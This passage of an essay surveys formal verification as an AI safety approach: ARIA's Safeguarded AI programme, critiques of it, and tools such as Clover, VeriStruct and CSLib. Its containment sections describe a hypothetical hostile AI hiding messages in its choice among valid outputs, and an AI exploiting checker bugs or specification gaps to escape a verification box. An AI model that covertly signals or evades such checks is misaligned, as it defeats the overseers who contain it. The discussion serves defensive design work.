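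Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software testing tool Hypothesis, presses this point in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). Dalrymple and colleagues thank him for his feedback on their paper. He likes formal verification and wants it in the portfolio, but thinks its advocates claim too much. In his view, even with a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather have researchers ask directly which harms worry them and why those harms would or wouldn't occur. His objection applies to a probability bound as much as to a full proof, since ε appears in both calculations.

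Dalrymple answered a similar doubt in *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. He argued that good scientific theories are short, even though good engineering designs can be incomprehensibly complicated, so people could audit the scientific assumptions and leave the long proofs to machines. He also stressed that people should be able to use a world model to answer questions such as whether the probability of three hurricanes at once is provably below 1%, and that the model need not be a simulator that forecasts events. But he thought the audit could take thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists working with AI, and nobody has attempted anything close to that.

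### DNA synthesis

In DNA synthesis, much depends on the exact specification. Hatfield-Dodds criticises a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper. He describes the proposal as requiring synthesis machines to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans, and says this would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since researchers don't even know what much of the DNA in humans does.

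Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same proposal more modestly, as machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. Such a machine could check each order against a biosafety board's list, and the proof would cover only that check and the hardware that enforces it. The board would handle the difficult biology. A list of permitted sequences would be safer than a list of banned ones, which can't include a pathogen nobody has thought of.

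However, the 2024 paper also includes the ambitious version, with the example of an AI that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful applications stays below a set bound. Hatfield-Dodds's criticism fully applies to this example, even though it requires only a bound, because calculating that bound takes a model that connects molecular structure to disease. The paper concedes in a footnote that a perfect model of physics wouldn't reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells, which someone has to observe.

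### Harms that nobody can define

Some requirements are hard to state even with a good model of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next, and people disagree about what counts as harm. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. If the specification uses a measurable substitute for harm, a capable system may find ways to satisfy the measure while still doing damage.

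A probability bound doesn't help here, because a verifier can't bound the probability of an event that nobody has defined. Specification mistakes happen even for a network with five inputs and five possible outputs, as with the aircraft property that researchers later judged to be wrongly specified.

The authors mostly reply by narrowing the task. Designers can forbid more than necessary, specify the behaviour of a whole system when its parts are hard to describe, and use AI to look for gaps in a draft. Narrowing works well when the goal is a machine that nobody can log into without the right credentials, but it is much less promising for a general chatbot. Dalrymple and colleagues add that most other approaches to AI safety also need some formal statement of what the system should do.

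### Containing the AI instead of proving it safe

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that the weights of large models are hopelessly difficult to reason about. He argues that even a model with a few billion parameters is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle, and that proofs which treat floating-point numbers as exact are irrelevant to the real program. These are serious problems for anyone who wants to verify a language model directly, but they do not apply to most of the 2024 proposal, in which the verifier can check the output and ignore the weights.

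Dalrymple compares unsafe AI to uranium, which engineers can use if they build the right vessel around it. In the plan he described to The Cognitive Revolution, the AI works in a sealed environment on a precisely stated problem. It must return a solution and a proof that the solution meets the specification. The solution may contain neural networks, but only small ones that each do a single job, so that people can check them.

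Even if an AI's answers are all correct, a hostile AI could send a message through its choice among them. If 1,024 designs for a mask all meet the specification, picking one can convey 10 bits. Dalrymple would therefore add tie-breaking rules, perhaps 50 of them, until only one design qualifies, and require a proof that no other does. The AI can then only give that answer or withhold it. The scheme still depends on a good specification, because the only answer to a badly stated problem can be harmful.

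He estimates that tasks with unique solutions of this kind account for between 5% and 12% of GDP. That is a lot of work, but it leaves out most of what companies want from AI. For the other tasks, Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit, verified software can match machine learning at what machine learning does best. He also thinks that AI used only as a tool is unstable, because a user can ask it for the best next action, feed the answer to a robot and repeat. Better proofs wouldn't solve this, because someone would still have to stop people from running AI outside the container. Dalrymple no longer expects governments and companies to agree on that.

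### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed Safeguarded AI, the programme Dalrymple started there to develop his version of the idea, with £59 million. The programme's original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and thereby build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

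ARIA has since changed the plan, dropping an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning and putting the money into software tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) that frontier models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought many of the abilities the project was meant to create would soon arrive anyway.

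ARIA later cancelled a planned funding round for systems that control physical processes. According to the programme's main page, *Safeguarded AI*, progress in AI had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk models might not become openly available. Earlier projects of this type continue. In one, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. The team is still working with companies to build and test applications.

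Nora Ammann, another of the 2024 paper's contributing authors, now directs the programme, and Dalrymple advises it. She writes in the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme, which runs until the end of 2027, therefore aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. Ammann cites an earlier American defence programme in which formally verified components, some aboard a crewed helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers.

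ARIA has since chosen eight cybersecurity projects, worth £22 million, to test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page lists another call for components whose main security properties have machine-checked proofs under clearly stated assumptions about the attacker. A separate team will then try to break them. Software is much easier to prove things about than a road or a human body, because its designers decide what it does and its behaviour has an exact description.

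Dalrymple still believes the larger idea is technically feasible, but in July 2026 he told The Cognitive Revolution that it was "too late" for this approach to be the main defence against dangerous superintelligence. In 2022 he had expected the work to take five to ten years. In July the world-modelling part was still almost entirely theory, and he expected the first useful tools at the end of 2027. He has still become far more optimistic about AI, mainly because recent models strike him as wiser than their predecessors, though he admits this rests more on his impressions than on empirical evidence. He now hopes that well-behaved AI systems will use the programme's tools to prove things to one another and cooperate against rogue ones.

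## Proofs for code that AI writes

Large language models are far too big for tools like Marabou, but a program one writes may be only ten lines long. In his November 2025 talk, Wu distinguished direct verification, which proves properties of the network itself, from output verification, which proves properties of what it produces. Output verification works only if the output has an exact meaning, as a program or a logical formula does. His example was software that turns plain-language questions into SQL, the language of database queries. He and his colleagues used formal verification to evaluate the leading systems and learned things about them that standard tests had not revealed.

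A proof about a program holds regardless of who or what wrote the program. The AI model that writes the code can therefore remain opaque, and its developer can retrain it without invalidating any earlier proof.

Barrett was already interested in this approach when he gave the keynote *When AR met AI* (2023; AR stands for automated reasoning), which covered AI-generated code alongside robustness and explainability. On 13 November 2025, the day of Wu's talk, he gave a Guaranteed Safe AI seminar called "When AI met AR". The announcement, Lummis's *GSAI Seminar November 2025* (2025), recommended two papers, including Clover.

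### Clover

Verification tools can translate code into logic and often find the proof on their own, but an expert usually has to write the specification. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), which Barrett co-wrote, proposes that AI should write the specification too. The paper's program then compares the code, a plain-English description of it, and the formal annotations that make up the specification.

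One of their examples is a function that finds the largest number m in a list a. The annotations require that

a has at least one element  
m ≥ a[k] for every position k  
m = a[k] for some position k

Without the last line, a function could return a number larger than anything in the list and still pass.

Clover first uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to prove that the code meets the annotations. In each of the other five checks, the language model GPT-4 is given only one of the three items and recreates another from it. Clover then compares the result with the original.

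| GPT-4 sees | GPT-4 writes | How Clover compares it with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Annotations | Code | Runs both on five test inputs |
| Description | Code | Runs both on five test inputs |
| Description | Annotations | Dafny proves that the two sets are equivalent |
| Annotations | Description | GPT-4 judges whether they mean the same |
| Code | Description | GPT-4 judges whether they mean the same |

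Only Dafny's two checks involve proofs, and one of those compares the annotations with GPT-4's translation of the English description. The link between English and logic therefore depends on the language model. When GPT-4 compared two descriptions, it often accepted them as matching even though one left out information that the other contained.

The researchers wrote 60 textbook-level programs and four faulty versions of each. The code in every faulty version still satisfied its annotations, so Dafny alone would have accepted all 240. Clover accepted none of them. It accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs when each check had one try, and 52 when each had ten. Recreating the annotations from the description was the most effective check, rejecting 221 of the faulty versions with one try and 204 with ten.

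Clover could still accept some faulty programs, even though it rejected all 240 in the test. A filter that let through 1% of faulty programs would have about a 9% chance of rejecting all 240 if they were independent. The evidence is weaker still because the programs came in groups of four, each group from the same original.

Clover also found mistakes in programs that other researchers had prepared. Of the 50 programs, 33 were within its scope, and it rejected nine of those. Six of the nine were wrong, mostly because the description contradicted the annotations. In a separate experiment, GPT-4 wrote code and annotations from the description alone, with 20 attempts per program. It got at least one attempt right for 41 of the 60 programs. Clover accepted a correct attempt for 39 of those 41 and accepted no wrong attempts.

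Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they replaced the problem of correctness with the easier one of consistency. The code and annotations can be fully consistent with a description that specifies the wrong behavior. The description also has to be precise enough to determine a single output for every input, and few requests to a chatbot are that precise.

### VeriStruct

*VeriStruct* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which Barrett also co-authored, extended the work from single functions to data structures, in which several functions share the same data. The user supplies Rust code and a set of tests. A language model adds the annotations, and the verifier Verus checks them.

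One of the data structures is a ring buffer, a queue that can start near the end of its memory block and continue at the beginning. The model first plans which kinds of annotation the code needs. It then describes the buffer more simply, as a sequence of items and a capacity, and states what must always be true of it, such as that the start and end positions lie within the memory block. Next it writes the specification of each function and hints for the proof. If Verus reports an error, VeriStruct sends the model instructions for that type of error and tries again, for up to five rounds.

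The tests help to expose specifications that are too weak. Suppose a test adds 5 to an empty queue, removes an item and checks that the item is 5. If the specification for removing an item doesn't state which item comes out, Verus can't prove that the test will pass, and VeriStruct prompts the model to strengthen the specification. This exposes gaps only in behaviour that the user's tests cover.

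VeriStruct, using OpenAI's o1 model, verified 10 of 11 modules and 128 of 129 functions. Claude Code, running the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed eight modules and 102 functions, while a simple loop that showed o1 its previous errors completed four modules and 52 functions. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, so these results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

### CSLib and Boole

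Barrett's current project, CSLib, is a library of computer science in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which a small trusted program, the kernel, checks every proof. It is modeled on Mathlib, the Lean library of mathematics. In the project's white paper, Barrett and seven co-authors show how much work older methods take with the example of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel whose proofs took more than 20 person-years. They want developers to build systems from components that have already been verified.

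One half of CSLib consists of definitions, algorithms and theorems. The other half is a set of tools for proving properties of ordinary code, built around an intermediate language called Boole that is meant to read like pseudocode. These tools will translate Rust, Python or C into Boole, then generate proof obligations, which are statements that together imply the code meets its specification. Each obligation becomes a goal to prove in Lean.

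The white paper includes a short Boole program, which looks like this in slightly simplified form:

```
requires n >= 0
sum := 0
i := 0
while i < n
    invariant i <= n and i*(i-1)/2 = sum
    sum := sum + i
    i := i + 1
assert sum = n*(n-1)/2
assert i = n
return sum
```

The lines that begin with "requires" and "assert" are the specification. The invariant is a statement that must be true before and after every pass through the loop. Boole's tools turn the program into four goals:

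1. The invariant holds at the start. Both i and sum are 0, and n is at least 0.
2. Each pass preserves it. If sum equals i(i − 1)/2, then adding i gives i(i + 1)/2, which is the same formula with i + 1 in place of i.
3. When the loop ends, sum equals n(n − 1)/2.
4. When the loop ends, i equals n, because the invariant keeps i from exceeding n and the loop continues as long as i is smaller.

The Lean command `smt` proves all four goals. It translates each goal into a query for an SMT solver, gets back an answer with a certificate, and rebuilds the certificate as a Lean proof for the kernel to check. The goals establish only what is true if the loop ends, but it clearly does end here because i grows by 1 on each pass.

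The white paper's caption describes the program as computing the sum of the first n positive integers. For n = 4, that sum is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, but the program adds 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 and returns 6. The proof is still valid because the assertion also gives 6, and Lean cannot check either one against the English caption.

In his May 2026 slides, Barrett listed the Lean kernel and the formal definition of the programming language as the things users would ultimately have to trust. For now they must also trust the translation into Boole, because an error there could produce a valid proof about a different program. Even a small kernel can have bugs, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, mentions a soundness bug in Lean itself.

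CSLib is still at an early stage. In February 2026 it contained several models of computation, a few elementary sorting and searching algorithms, and a first version of Boole. *Computer Science as Infrastructure* (2026) describes the library's first shared foundations, including ways of defining how programs run. In May, Barrett still listed larger programs and realistic programming languages among the next steps. The white paper's tentative roadmap is to cover many of the algorithms in a typical undergraduate course by the end of 2026 and to verify at least one sizeable real-world system from end to end by the end of 2027.

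### Proofs are getting cheaper

In the abstract of the May talk, Barrett describes a future in which "AI only generates fully verified code". He thinks this would take a massive joint effort by universities and companies.

The work of producing proofs is becoming less of an obstacle. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The models found the proof on 18 October, and OpenAI had a Lean version the next day.

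Barrett warned in his slides that writing Lean proofs is very different from reasoning about code. Some earlier results that Max Tegmark reported in the talk *Provably Safe AI* support this. When people wrote only the specification and AI wrote both the code and the proof, the AI succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean.

The gap has since narrowed. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. This is strong evidence against the old objection that verifying real software takes too much expert work. But the proofs cover a limited set of failures, and a library that meets the specification could still return wrong answers. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's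 No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that the programs exit normally, without crashes, memory errors or failed assertions, for inputs under 64 megabytes in a modelled computing environment.

Absence of crashes is a convenient property to prove because almost everyone wants it and the same specification works for many programs. The intended behavior differs from program to program, so someone has to specify it each time.

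### Does the specification state what people want?

Suppose a developer asks an AI system for a verified sorting function and specifies only that the output must be in order. A function that returns an empty list for every input satisfies this, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The white paper's theorem about merge sort, a standard sorting algorithm, avoids the problem by requiring two things of every list xs:

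IsSorted(mergeSort(xs)) and Perm(mergeSort(xs), xs)

The Perm condition requires the output to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. A separate theorem bounds the number of comparisons at about n log₂ n for a list of n elements. But the program counts only the steps that its author marked by hand, and the white paper warns that users could get these marks wrong.

Experts overlook such gaps too. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) discusses a specification GPT-4 wrote for a function that finds the elements common to two lists. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and forbade repeats. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but an empty list always satisfies it, because it doesn't require the result to include the common elements. An automated test exposed the mistake by checking whether the specification rejected deliberately altered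 outputs.

Sometimes the user's request is unclear. Lahiri, a Microsoft researcher who also worked on VeriStruct, gives the example of removing duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One user might want 1, 2, 3, 4, while another might want every repeated number removed, leaving 1, 3, 4. Each reading can be specified precisely, and a program can be proved to meet that specification. Lahiri argues that only the user can decide which reading is right.

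One remedy is to ask the user what the code should do in ambiguous cases. TiCoder, a system Lahiri helped develop, looks for inputs on which several candidate programs disagree and asks which result the user wants. In a study of 15 professional developers, participants correctly judged 84% of AI-written code with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it, though the tasks were small benchmark problems. Lahiri says it is still unclear how to specify software with changing data, many simultaneous operations and complex dependencies.

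Mathematicians face a version of this problem even though their statements are usually much more precise. Xena reports that of 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that this code stated the theorem, but a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the code could easily have assumed that it did.

### Containment and misuse

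Barrett expects verified code to help with AI safety more broadly. In his slides, he calls reasoning about code "base camp" for the Everest of AI safety and suggests that AI agents could attach proofs to the code they exchange, so that they wouldn't have to trust one another. He also argues that the formal framework would bind even a superintelligent AI. That is plausible in a narrow sense, since greater intelligence doesn't make a false theorem provable. But a more intelligent AI would be more likely to find a bug in the checker or a gap in the specification, and the framework binds only systems whose operators refuse to run unverified code.

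*May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises a similar proposal as "a boxing strategy, not alignment". Boxing means controlling what passes between an AI and the world, without changing what the AI is trying to do. Barrett uses the word "containment", so he does not claim to have solved alignment. But the criticism identifies a limit of output verification, because a model that has produced a thousand verified programs may still have harmful aims.

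People can have harmful aims too, and Barrett worries most about bad human actors. Verified software would leave them fewer flaws to exploit, but a proof of correctness is as useful to a criminal as to anyone else. For example, ransomware would be fully verified if its developer proved that it encrypts every file and restores them all once the victim pays.
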